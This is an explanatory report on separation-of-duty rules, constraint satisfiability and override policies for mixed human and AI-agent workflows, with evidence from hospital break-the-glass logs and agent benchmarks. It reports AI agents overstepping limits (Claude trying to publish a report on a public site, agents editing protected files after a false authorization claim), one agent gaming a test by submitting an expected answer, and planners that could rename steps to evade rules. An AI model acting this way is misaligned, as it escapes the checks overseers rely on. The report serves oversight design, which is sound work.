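A workflow with variable steps is *strongly satisfiable* if every version of it has a valid plan. For example, suppose any change that touches customer data needs a second review. The second reviewer must differ from the first, come from outside the writer's model family, and not run the security check. Under R1 to R4, the ordinary version still has four valid plans, but the longer one has none, because b1 is the only agent outside model A. The workflow is therefore satisfiable but not strongly satisfiable. Adding c1, the third model's deployment, fixes this, because b1 and c1 can do one review each.

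Ten independent optional steps allow 1,024 versions of a workflow, so checking every version could take a long time. Usually the team only needs to check the version with every optional step. If that version has a valid plan, removing steps from the plan can't break a separation rule, a binding rule or an upper limit. It can break a rule that requires at least four principals, because a shorter version may involve too few. If some steps are alternatives to one another, the team has to check the longest version of each alternative.

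Strong satisfiability doesn't guarantee that a run can finish when nobody knows in advance which branch it will take. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Alice or Bob may perform the first step, but only Alice may perform the second. One branch requires the same person to do both steps, and the other requires different people. Each branch has a valid plan, but the workflow branches only after the first step. If Alice takes that step, the second branch becomes impossible, and if Bob takes it, the first does. No monitor can prevent this, so the company has to choose the branch earlier or let Bob perform the second step too.

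A team could also check a weaker condition, that every version can be completed with at most a set number of broken constraints. Without c1, allowing one is enough for the software team, because b1 could do both reviews, or the model A deployment that didn't write the change could do the second one. The shortcut for optional steps works here too, since removing a step can't add a violation of a separation rule. In general, though, this check has the same form as static resilience (for every version, some plan works), so it may be considerably harder than an ordinary satisfiability check.

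Such a budget should list which constraints a run may break, because otherwise it would allow a breach of R3 as readily as a repeated reviewer. It should also cover the whole run. If it reset each time the planner revised its list of steps, a planner that revised the list five times could break five rules.

### What a monitor can promise when a language model plans the work

These monitors date from 2005 to 2017 and were tested on workflows whose possible steps were known in advance. A language model can propose steps that nobody anticipated, which creates two problems before any dead end arises.

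Leaving out steps makes a workflow easier to complete, and a monitor that checks only whether the remaining steps have a valid plan will accept a list with no review step. The team therefore has to specify which steps are compulsory and under what conditions. The rules also refer to particular steps, so a planner could escape R3 by calling a deployment "final configuration". It is safer to attach the rules to actions, so that anything that uses production credentials counts as a deployment, whatever the planner calls it.

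With those protections in place, the least restrictive approach is to check again whenever the planner changes its list of steps. The monitor keeps the completed steps fixed, adds the new ones with their rules, and accepts the change only if a valid plan exists. The check takes much less time than a language model takes to produce the new list. But it guarantees a valid plan only for the last list the monitor accepted. If the work turns out to need a step that nobody may perform, the monitor can reject the step, but the work still cannot be completed without it.

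In the software team with c1, a1 writes a change, c1 reviews it and b1 runs the security check, all of which the rules allow. The planner then discovers that the change touches customer data and adds the second review. Nobody is left to do it, because c1 has already reviewed the change and b1 has checked its security. h1 could redo the security check, which would formally free b1 for the second review, but b1 would already have formed a view of the change, which R2 was meant to prevent.

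A fixed template avoids this. The planner can organize research and coding freely, but every change then goes through the same release steps, of which the second review is optional. The monitor plans for the longest version from the start, so it refuses b1's request to run the security check. *Automatically Finding Execution Scenarios to Deploy Security-Sensitive Workflows* (Dos Santos, Ranise and colleagues, 2017) shows that much of the analysis of a template can be done once and reused by organizations with different authorization lists. The template is less flexible than the ordinary version, since it allows only 12 of the 24 plans that version has with c1, and a person has to revise it when the release process needs a new kind of step. The monitor also has to record who helped with the research and coding, because b1 can't independently review code it helped to write.

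The third approach is to reserve scarce reviewers, for example by keeping b1 free for reviews until it is clear how many the change needs. This takes one line of policy and no solver, but b1 may sit idle while work waits. Many more runs are delayed if the team also refuses to start unless everyone who might be needed is present. If each principal is available for 95% of runs, 98.4% of runs can go ahead under R1 to R4 with c1. Requiring b1, c1, h1, h2 and at least one writer, so that the second review stays possible, lowers this to 0.95⁴ × 0.9975, or about 81.2%. If few changes touch customer data, most of that waiting is unnecessary. The team could instead reserve b1 only while both h1 and h2 are available, and accept that an occasional run will need repair.

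Using a template for the release steps and fresh checks for everything else is probably best for most teams. The template gives a firm guarantee for the steps where mistakes are hardest to undo, and the planner stays free in the rest of the workflow, where a dead end only means repeating some work. The unrestricted part still needs a limit on added steps, because a planner could always have a valid plan and still keep adding steps without finishing.

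## Handling exceptions without making them routine

Templates and monitors don't help when a workflow has no valid plan and the work can't wait. Suppose the software team has to release an urgent security fix while R1 to R5 are all in force, before it has authorized c1. A permanent repair needs several rule owners to agree, and attackers may find the flaw before the owners reach agreement. Somebody will have to break a rule for this one change. It's better to settle beforehand which rule that should be, who may decide to break it and what happens afterwards.

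### Finding the least bad plan

Crampton, Gutin and Karapetyan (2015), in *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, proposed giving every violation a weight, which could be an estimate of its risk, and looking for the plan with the lowest total. In this problem, the Valued WSP, the total weight of a plan π is

w(π) = w_C(π) + w_A(π),

where w_C(π) covers the constraints that the plan breaks and w_A(π) covers the steps it gives to unauthorized principals. A workflow is satisfiable exactly when the lowest possible total is zero.

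The weights can reflect how badly a plan breaks a rule. If at most three principals may handle five sensitive steps, using four might carry a weight of 5 and using five a weight of 10. Authorization weights can depend on all the steps a principal takes on, so a second unauthorized step can add little weight if it is closely related to the first.

For user-independent constraints, the method extends the search through groupings of steps. All plans with the same grouping break the same constraints to the same extent, so the method calculates the constraint weight once per grouping. It then finds the lowest-weight way to assign the groups to different principals, which is a weighted bipartite matching problem. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, solves this in time proportional to n³ for n principals. The answer is the lowest-weight result over all groupings. The whole search takes O*(2^(k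 log k)) time for k steps, the same bound as for the ordinary check.

Crampton and colleagues tested a branch-and-bound version, which abandons a partial grouping once it can't beat the best plan found so far. They compared it with CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, on random workflows with ten employees per step and ten outside consultants. Each program had an hour per workflow. With 20 steps, both solved every workflow, but on the harder sets CPLEX averaged up to nine minutes and branch-and-bound about a tenth of a second. With 30 steps, branch-and-bound still solved every workflow, while CPLEX solved between 3% and 31% of those in the three hardest sets. With 35 steps, branch-and-bound solved 48% of the hardest set.

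Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a team whose workflow has ten or fifteen steps. But the researchers chose the weights for the experiment, so the results can't show whether an organization would accept the plans.

### The cheapest exceptions for the software team

Suppose the team has agreed on these weights.

| Constraint | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| s2 ≠ s1 (nobody reviews their own change) | 10 |
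| s3 ≠ s1 (the writer doesn't check security) | 8 |
| s3 ≠ s2 (the reviewer doesn't check security) | 8 |
| s4 ≠ s3 (the security checker doesn't approve) | 8 |
| s5 ≠ s1 (the writer doesn't deploy) | 6 |
| s2 ≁ s1 (the reviewer's model family differs from the writer's) | 5 |
| s5 ≠ s2 (the reviewer doesn't deploy) | 4 |
| s5 ≁ s1 (the deployer's model family differs from the writer's) | 3 |

For now, the authorization lists still hold, which leaves 72 plans to score. The theorem doesn't cover this workflow because the two rules about model families aren't user-independent. But a script can score all 72 plans directly. The table gives one of the lowest-cost plans for each situation. When a1 and a2 are both present, swapping them gives another plan with the same cost.

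| Absent | Least total | Plan | Broken constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 3 | a1 writes, b1 reviews, h1 checks security, h2 approves, a2 deploys | s5 ≁ s1 |
| a2 | 4 | a1 writes, b1 reviews, h1 checks security, h2 approves, b1 deploys | s5 ≠ s2 |
| h2 | 5 | a1 writes, a2 reviews, b1 checks security, h1 approves, b1 deploys | s2 ≁ s1 |
| b1 | 12 | a1 writes, a2 reviews, h1 checks security, h2 approves, a2 deploys | s2 ≁ s1, s5 ≠ s2, s5 ≁ s1 |

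When h2 is absent, the plan moves b1 from the review to the security check, which frees h1 to approve. Model A then reviews its own family's work, but a second model still examines the change during the security check. A hurried manager would probably keep the usual plan and let h1 approve as well, but h1 would then be approving h1's own security check, and the total would be higher, at 8 + 3 = 11.

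This only works if the team knows about the absence early enough. If h2 leaves after b1 has reviewed the change and h1 has checked it, the lowest possible total for finishing the task is 11. A monitor can recalculate the lowest total before each step, keeping the completed steps fixed, and warn when a request would make the eventual exception more serious.

### Keeping authorization and constraint breaches apart

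Adding authorization breaches and constraint breaches into one total requires deciding how much each kind counts relative to the other. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* argues for keeping them separate, because authorization lists are often a local administrator's choice, while constraints may come from law. A plan is *Pareto optimal* if no other plan lowers the weight of one kind of breach without raising the weight of the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of trade-offs that Pareto optimal plans offer.

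For example, suppose b1 is unavailable and the team would consider only two kinds of unauthorized step: letting a person review a change (authorization weight 1) or write one (weight 4). The front then has three points. In all three plans, h1 checks security and h2 approves.

| Plan | Authorization weight | Constraint weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a1 writes, a2 reviews and deploys | 0 | 12 |
| a1 writes, h2 reviews, a2 deploys | 1 | 3 |
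| h2 writes, a1 reviews, a2 deploys | 4 | 0 |

The last two plans would tie at 4 if the team simply added the weights, but they carry different risks. If h2 reviews the change, h2 approves something that somebody else wrote, whereas if h2 writes the change, h2 approves their own work. Only the authorization lists had prevented that self-approval, so a constraint weight of zero doesn't prove that an exception is safe.

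A team can also cap one weight and minimize the other. For instance, if the constraints come from law, it could require a constraint weight of zero and then look for the plan with the least authorization weight.

With user-independent constraints, a program can compute the whole front in O*(2^(k log k)) time. In the worst case, the front has as many points as there are groupings, 115,975 for ten steps, so listing them all takes that much work. The front for one lightly constrained random workflow had only two points, with authorization and constraint weights of (0, 1) and (5, 0). Upper limits on both weights shorten the list and speed up the search. According to *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (2019), later work extended the approach to more than two objectives.

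### Who sets the weights

The owners of the rules should probably set the weights together, before anyone has a stuck change to release. A developer with a deadline will underestimate the risk of breaking a rule, and an owner may exaggerate it to protect their rule. The owners can compare pairs of breaches more easily than they can assign numbers. For example, they might decide whether they would rather have the reviewer or the writer's model deploy a change.

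Some disagreements about weights don't affect which plan is chosen, so the owners can save their discussion for those that do. When h2 is absent, the weight on the reviewer's model family would have to rise from 5 to more than 11 before a different plan ranked first. But when everyone is present, raising the weight on the deployer's model family from 3 to 5 is enough to make b1 both review and deploy.

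Totals can also mislead in several ways:

- **Overlapping rules count twice.** An agent that reviews its own change also breaks the rule about the reviewer's model family, so self-review costs 15 instead of the 10 in the table. A writer who deploys costs 9 instead of 6.
- **Breaches can make one another worse.** With b1 absent, the three breaches add up to 12, but all of them weaken the protection against a blind spot in model A. Only h1 and h2 are left to catch it. The combined risk could be larger than the sum.
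- **The total covers only one run.** With R1 to R5 in force, every change costs at least 3. If the team accepts that price fifty times, it has in effect repealed a rule without deciding to.

Crampton and colleagues note that their method also works with other formulas for combining the constraint weights. Using only the highest weight would avoid adding unlike risks together, but b1's absence and h2's absence would then both score 5, even though b1's absence breaks two more rules. Whoever decides should therefore see the list of broken rules as well as the total.

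### Rules that should have no price

For rules that nobody may break, such as those required by law, Crampton and colleagues suggest assigning the maximum penalty. But a finite penalty, however large, still allows a plan to break the rule. In their experiments, breaking a separation rule carried a penalty of a million, while many lesser breaches carried 10 or less. On the hardest workflows with 35 steps, the best plans the solver CPLEX had found when its one-hour limit expired had an average total penalty of almost three million. Many of those plans must have broken rules that the researchers meant to be practically unbreakable.

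It's safer to keep some rules as ordinary constraints, so that the program can report that no acceptable plan exists. These include the EU requirement that two people verify a biometric identification, and any rule whose breach the organization couldn't undo or explain afterwards. The rule that only people can approve changes is another good candidate.

None of the plans for a single absence breaks R1, R2 or R3, so the software team can make all three unbreakable and still release a fix when any one principal is away. Only R4 and R5 need penalties for being broken. If b1 and h2 are both absent, h1 would have to both check security and approve the change, so the change waits.

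### Overrides with limited authority

A workflow also needs rules for who may use the least bad plan. *W-RBAC A Workflow Security Model Incorporating Controlled Overriding of Constraints* (Wainer, Barthelmess and Kumar, 2003) assigns each constraint a priority and lets certain roles override constraints up to a given priority. A manager with the privilege override(5) can set aside any constraint with priority 5 or lower. Some constraints have a priority so high that no role can override them.

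When no one can perform a task, the manager names somebody to do it. The system finds the highest-priority constraint the assignment would break, and allows the assignment only if the manager's level is high enough to override it. It records the assignment with that constraint's priority, which Wainer and colleagues call its level of compliance. Managers can't override authorization lists, so the chosen person must still have permission to perform the task. Each override covers only one task in one run.

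In the paper's example, Jose receives a technical question from an important client, and under company policy, whoever receives a question should answer it. Jose is on vacation when the answer is ready, so a colleague delivers it. The rule exists mainly to give clients a personal contact, and breaking it does little harm. Wainer and colleagues would be more reluctant to override a separation rule about hiring an outside specialist.

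Levels are easier to agree on than weights, because an organization only has to rank its rules. However, levels can't be summed across several breaches. If the software team used its weights as priorities, a manager with override(5) could authorize all three breaches in the plan for b1's absence, although their weights total 12.

One override can also make the next one easier. After an assignment breaks a rule of priority 5, the system ignores that assignment when it checks rules of priority 5 or lower, so that the recorded breach doesn't contradict everything that follows. Suppose a manager lets a2 review a1's change, and a2 then asks to deploy it. The system no longer detects that the reviewer is deploying the change, which breaks a rule of priority 4. It detects only that the deployer shares the writer's model family, which breaks a rule of priority 3, so somebody with override(3) could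 approve a breach that should require override(4). A team that adopts this scheme should check later steps against the whole history and keep a running total.

Wainer and colleagues built a prototype but didn't test it in an organization. The best evidence of how people use overrides comes from hospitals.

### What hospital logs show

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may urgently need records that the normal rules keep closed. Many hospitals therefore let staff grant themselves access, known as "breaking the glass" (*Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*). The usual safeguards are that staff must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*.

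In practice, these overrides can become ordinary. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a hospital record system and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse wasn't feasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were uninformative. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports that staff in Norway opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and that about 45% of users did so. These figures may come from the same logs, so they may not be independent evidence.

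Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to document the reason for emergency access and the organization to follow up each incident as a nonconformity (a departure from its own rules). This is workable for ten incidents a month, but not for tens of thousands. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated access in a fictional setting and concluded that a large hospital couldn't audit every override, and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job. Software can help choose which overrides to review. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) used behavior analysis to help find possible misuse of emergency access at a large Dutch hospital.

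*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) provides more detailed evidence from a Portuguese hospital. It covers access to genetic reports, which Portuguese law restricts to certain specialists. The record system didn't enforce this restriction until May 2009. After that, anyone else who tried to open a report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing.

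From May 2009 to December 2012, unauthorized users tried to open a report 5,608 times. They continued past the warning in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in the other 2,537. Some who gave up may not have needed the report, but 93% simply closed the browser. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that they may have mistaken the warning for a fault or thought that closing the window would leave no record.

Attempts by all users rose from about 55 a month before the change to more than 140 afterwards, but the number of genetic reports grew by almost the same factor, from 2,875 to 7,774, so the increase may not mean that the override invited use. Successful unauthorized access rose from about 47 to 70 times a month, but fell by almost half relative to the number of reports. This is only a comparison over time, but it supports the view that a warning and a compulsory reason discourage some access.

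The access list also appears to have been wrong. Unauthorized users made 91% of all attempts after the change. Of those who continued, 27% selected the reason that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorized group. Another third wrote their own reason, and about half of those said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. One user typed 124 times that they had requested the test. Ferreira and colleagues recommended reviewing the policy. Adding the requesting doctors to the list would probably have prevented many of the overrides.

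### What agent products do after a refusal

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. Anthropic explains that Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This fallback stops an agent from trying alternatives indefinitely, but it depends on the number of blocks, not on how dangerous the next action is. It also returns the decision to a person, and people caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial.

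Auto mode also has hard denials, which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve. The main example is sending code or secrets outside the organization. Organizations can add their own rules that apply even when a user asks for the action. In one incident at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

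A hard denial doesn't make an action impossible, because the user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Leaving auto mode also restores any broad allow-rules the user has written, which auto mode had suspended, so switching modes to run one command removes other protections until the user switches back. An organization that wants a limit nobody can bypass has to enforce it elsewhere, for instance by withholding the credentials the action needs.

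AC4A, a research prototype described by Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, checks an agent's access to application programming interfaces and web pages. When it refuses a request, it shows the user which permission is missing. The user can choose one of four responses:

- **Ask:** The agent asks the user to grant the missing permission.
- **Skip:** The agent suggests a way around the blocked resource or asks how to proceed.
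- **Infer:** A language model drafts the permission, and the user has to approve it.
- **YOLO:** A language model drafts and grants the permission without asking, and the agent tries again until it succeeds.

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure when users also write the permissions themselves. Infer and YOLO let an attacker try to manipulate the model that drafts the permissions, and Sharma and Grossman call YOLO "not secure at all" apart from its log. YOLO may still be useful in an experiment to measure how often an agent could have continued without help.

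Granting a permission in AC4A changes the rules instead of breaching them once, so it isn't strictly an override. The new permission stays until the user removes it, so an exception made for one urgent task can easily outlast that task. Removing the permission may also have no effect if a broader one covers the same resource. For example, removing access to October's calendar changes nothing while the agent can still read the whole year.

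| | W-RBAC | Hospital in Porto | Claude Code's auto mode | AC4A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may override | A manager with a high enough level | The person who wants access | The user | The user, or a model in YOLO mode |
| For how long | One task in one run | One report | One approved action, or until the user switches back | Until the user removes the permission |
| What the system records | The assignment and the priority of the broken rule | The attempt and the reason | Anthropic's announcement describes no override log | Permissions created, removed and used |
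| What prompts a rule change | Nothing automatic | An analysis of the log | Nothing automatic | The override is itself a rule change |

W-RBAC has the tightest limits on who may override and for how long, while the Porto system collects the most useful information for correcting the rule. None of the four automatically triggers a review of a rule after repeated exceptions, so a team would have to add that itself.

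### Whether an override path relieves pressure or invites use

An official way to break a rule might lead people to break it more often, because it makes the breach respectable. They can start to treat a weight of 3 as permission rather than a penalty. Overrides can also hide a bad rule, because work continues and nobody complains. The Norwegian figures show how common overrides can become, and more frequent prompts could make the problem worse. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) reports that some US health organizations require staff to break the glass for every patient, which risks teaching them to click through the prompts.

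But refusing all exceptions doesn't stop people from making them. They may share accounts, rename steps or exempt themselves permanently, and the broad allow-rules in Claude Code suggest that many prefer a lasting exemption to repeated interruptions. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because permission fatigue was pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. This is weak evidence because it is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but it fits the pattern. A recorded override for a single run does less harm than a permanent exemption with no record.

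Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how often the rules block legitimate work. The software team can estimate this from its availability figures. Under R1 to R4, absences block about one run in seven, so people would soon expect an override. Adding c1 reduces this to about one in sixty, which is rare enough for somebody to examine each case. With R1 to R5 and no c1, every run needs an override, and the least bad plan is useful only until the team repairs the rules.

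The danger may also be smaller for a team like this one than hospital experience suggests. In an emergency, hospital staff grant themselves access because a patient could die while they wait for someone else. A software team usually has time to reach a second person. If the rule's owner has to approve each override, overriding takes some effort, and the owner learns how often the rule blocks work.

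The operations team owns the rule about the deployer's model family, so its lead would approve the override for the urgent fix, limited to this change and to a2. When h2 is absent, the AI risk group should approve the breach of R4, because if h1 did, the same person would permit the exception and approve the change. Each owner also needs a deputy, or nobody will be able to approve an override when the owner is away.

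Agents may calculate the least bad plan and request an override, but they shouldn't grant one. They also shouldn't accept a message as proof that an override has been granted, since some agents in Zhang's tests edited protected files after a false claim of authorization. The owner's signed approval should go directly to the monitor, which can confirm that the approval names the run, the rule and the principal, and reject it once that run ends.

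The team can also limit how many times a rule may be overridden before its owner must change it or justify keeping it. For a rule that should block one run in sixty, a team that makes about sixty changes a month might set the limit at two overrides a month. If the owner does neither by an agreed date, the monitor could reject further overrides of that rule. Work would stop again, but people would know which rule had stopped it and who had to fix it.

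## Measuring whether the rules hold in use

A limit on overrides works only if the team counts them, but the count alone is hard to interpret. A team with two overrides a month may have rules that fit its work, or it may have learned to release changes outside the workflow. A reviewer has to compare several measures to tell which is true.

### Six measures

In the table, a run is one attempt to take a piece of work through the workflow. A run is legitimate if the organization would want the work finished. Someone outside the team should judge this for a sample of runs. A run is blocked if it reaches a step that nobody available is allowed to perform.

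| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked share | Blocked legitimate runs ÷ all legitimate runs | Far above what the expected absences predict |
| Share finished inside the rules | Legitimate runs finished with no breach or override ÷ all legitimate runs | It falls while total completion stays the same |
| Override rate, per rule | Runs that overrode the rule ÷ runs in which it applied | Above the owner's limit, or zero when many runs are blocked |
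| Approval rate | Approvals ÷ all decisions, per reviewer | Reviewers also approve changes with planted defects |
| Waiting time | Time from the block until a permitted principal takes the step or the run ends | A few very long waits, or many abandoned runs |
| Standing exemptions | Permanent exemptions in force, and the share of runs they cover | Steady growth, or exemptions with no end date |

The software team can compare its blocked share with its availability figures. Under R1 to R4 with c1, absences should block about one run in sixty. If one run in ten is blocked instead, the cause is probably that absences coincide more often than the team assumed, that an authorization list is out of date, or that the monitor refuses requests it should grant. For comparison, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that a system with separated duties wrongly denied 6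 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1% (95% interval 5.2% to 22.2%).

An ordinary completion rate includes tasks that agents completed while breaking a rule. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites an older benchmark in which web agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. Agents can also follow the rules and still fail the task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested sixteen agent systems on customer-service tasks. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%. They succeeded in 82.1% of trials on tasks without prohibitions, though those tasks may also have been easier in other ways.

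Somebody also has to check whether a finished run did what it was meant to do. In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, an agent processed the same purchase twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed the checks, and only the customer's doubled loyalty points revealed the mistake.

### What an override rate near zero can mean

A rule's override rate will be near zero if the rule rarely gets in the way, but also if people have found an easier way around it that leaves no record. The other measures can help tell these cases apart.

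| What else the team finds | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Few blocked runs, and a recorded run for every release | The rule fits the work |
| Many blocked runs and long waits | People are waiting, or don't know how to request an override |
| Few blocked runs, but a growing number of exemptions | Exemptions have replaced the rule |
| Releases with no recorded run | People are working outside the workflow |

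The last row needs data from a source that the workflow software doesn't control. The team could compare the production system's list of deployments with the monitor's record of runs. If production received 312 changes and the monitor recorded 300, 12 changes bypassed every rule, and none appears in the override rate.

Too few blocked runs can also indicate a problem. If about one run in sixty is blocked, the team should expect about five blocked runs in 300. If absences were independent from run to run, the chance of seeing none would be 0.7%. A reviewer who finds no blocked runs should therefore check how the monitor records them before treating this as a good result.

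*LatentRiskBench* (2026) gives an example of how little recorded violations can reveal about policy risk. In a four-week audit of an online retailer's marketing agent, the recorded violation rate was 0.08 and the task success rate was 0.92. But the audit also reconstructed the state behind the agent's actions, and it put unresolved policy risk at 0.61.

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because it may mean that people are careless or that the rule is wrong, as the access list at the Portuguese hospital probably was.

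### Whether approvals involve real review

A high approval rate, such as Claude Code's 97%, is hard to interpret because most of the work may deserve approval. A rising rate is just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

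Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. Later changes were no smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories fell during those months. However, they didn't directly measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates in that period. If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

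*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting materially wrong proposals to test whether reviewers catch them, with a safeguard that stops the proposed actions before they have any effect. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of the reviews in a sample.

The test needs good changes as well as bad ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every defect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 volunteers on both prohibited and legitimate actions. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of prohibited actions and 91.7% of legitimate ones. When they could also see the user's original restrictions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5% and 87.5%, and the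 median decision took 38.6 seconds instead of 16.3.

If reviewers miss planted defects, asking for more approvals may make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire, so safety is greatest when agents refer only some of their actions to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded review can stop working long before a visible failure gets through, so the team should plant defects regularly rather than wait for an incident.

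The team should record time spent blocked separately from time spent in an ordinary queue, because a queue is a staffing problem, whereas a blocked run may need a different rule. In Yu and colleagues' study, for example, the median time from the opening of a change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes spent longer in a queue. The clock for a blocked run should start when nobody available is allowed to take the step. The team should also include abandoned runs and runs that are still waiting, because counting only the runs that eventually continued would leave out the worst delays.

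### Lost work under stricter security policies

A study that measures only protection will favor rules that stop everything, and one that measures only completion will favor having no rules. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the work lost as restrictions tightened. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, three times per task under each of three policies:

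- **Control:** The agent has full administrator rights and open access to files and the network.
- **Non-root:** The agent runs as an ordinary user.
- **NIST-derived high:** The agent is also limited to 205 approved internet domains and a small set of writable folders, and it can't gain extra privileges.

The restrictions correspond to controls in the NIST catalogue, and the operating system enforced them. The agents weren't told about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when an action failed.

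Davidovich and colleagues checked which tasks were still possible under the strictest policy before blaming the agents for lost work. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote permitted solutions for another 32. The remaining seven were impossible because six required a change to a protected part of the system and one needed a file from a blocked website.

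Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest fall in success but the largest rise in cost, so a team that measured only completion would have missed most of the policy's effect on that agent. Excluding the seven impossible tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. A team that doesn't check whether tasks can still be solved under its policy will therefore blame its agents for failures that the policy made inevitable.

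Most of the drop in success on the solvable tasks came, predictably, from the 32 that needed a new solution. Average success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the other 50 it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. Like the agents in the studies of impossible tasks, these agents rarely stopped early. The extra failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions.

Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 trials under the strictest policy, and agents met at least one denial in 675 of them, or about a third. But the number of denials is an unreliable measure of lost work. About a third of trials on the seven impossible tasks recorded no denials, because an agent that never attempts a prohibited action triggers no denial. In 13 trials of the task with the blocked file, the agent passed by submitting the expected answer, although the policy prevented it from getting the data it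 needed to calculate it.

The study measures the downsides of the restrictions, but not how much they improved safety. The restrictions limit what one agent can access but don't separate duties between agents, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to rules like R1 to R5.

### Tests that refusing everything can't pass

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, score protection and useful work together. Each test pairs a prohibited use of some information with an authorized use that the task requires. Let D be 1 if the prohibited use happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be 1 if the authorized use succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the pair is

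C = (1 − D)A.

As in AgentAbstain, a system that refuses everything or permits everything scores zero. The researchers calculate C for each pair before averaging, because separate averages could hide a system that gets one half of every pair wrong.

In each scenario of the main experiment, the agents had to pass on one piece of information and withhold a similar, prohibited one that an attacking model tried to extract. A reviewer that looked only for sensitive types of content withheld about 88% of the prohibited values but scored zero, because it never let the matching authorized value through. When the reviewer knew which value had which permission, the score rose to about 97%. Adding software that automatically removed the prohibited value raised the score to about 99%, and no prohibited value was released word for word in 2,304 trials.

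Another experiment split protected information among several agents. Checking each agent's contribution separately let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions, while checking the combined information let through none. Both methods allowed the same 459 of 480 authorized actions. However, the scenarios were constructed, and the count of releases would miss any protected value that an agent had reworded.

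The software team can test its monitor in the same way. In one case of each pair, h1 checks a change and h2 asks to approve it, which the monitor should allow. In the other, h1 checks the change and then asks to approve it, which R3 prohibits. Under R1 to R5 without c1, a correct monitor would refuse every run from the start, so it would prevent every prohibited release but score zero.

Paired tests use prepared cases, so a team also needs to know how people use the controls. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people supervising an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some people approved or denied each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, and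 people still completed most of the required work. But the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did, and the time saved was uncertain once setup was included.

Permissive standing rules explain little of the overreach. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. Counting exemptions would have revealed only the other 15, so a team also needs to test its approvals.

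### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the software team has completed 300 runs without overriding a particular rule. If the runs are independent and the true override rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true rate were above this bound, a record with no violations would occur less than 5% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026) approximates the bound as 3/n for n runs without an event. Here n should include only the runs in which the rule applied. If only 30 of the 300 changes needed a second review, the bound for a rule about second reviews is 9.5%.

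A reported rate of 0% should come with its denominator. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that, without a denominator or a rounding convention, "0%" may not even mean zero events.

The larger problem is that the runs probably aren't independent. Blocked runs cluster because their causes last. If h2 is away for a week, no change that needs h2 can proceed, and an outage of model B affects every run that depends on b1. The same obstacle can also block some kinds of work repeatedly. In *Permission Denied*, five tasks accounted for more than half of all denials. Overrides tend to cluster with the blocks that prompt them.

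The formula for correlated judges also applies here. If runs come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n runs give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. At sixty changes a month, 300 runs take about 20 weeks, at 15 runs a week.
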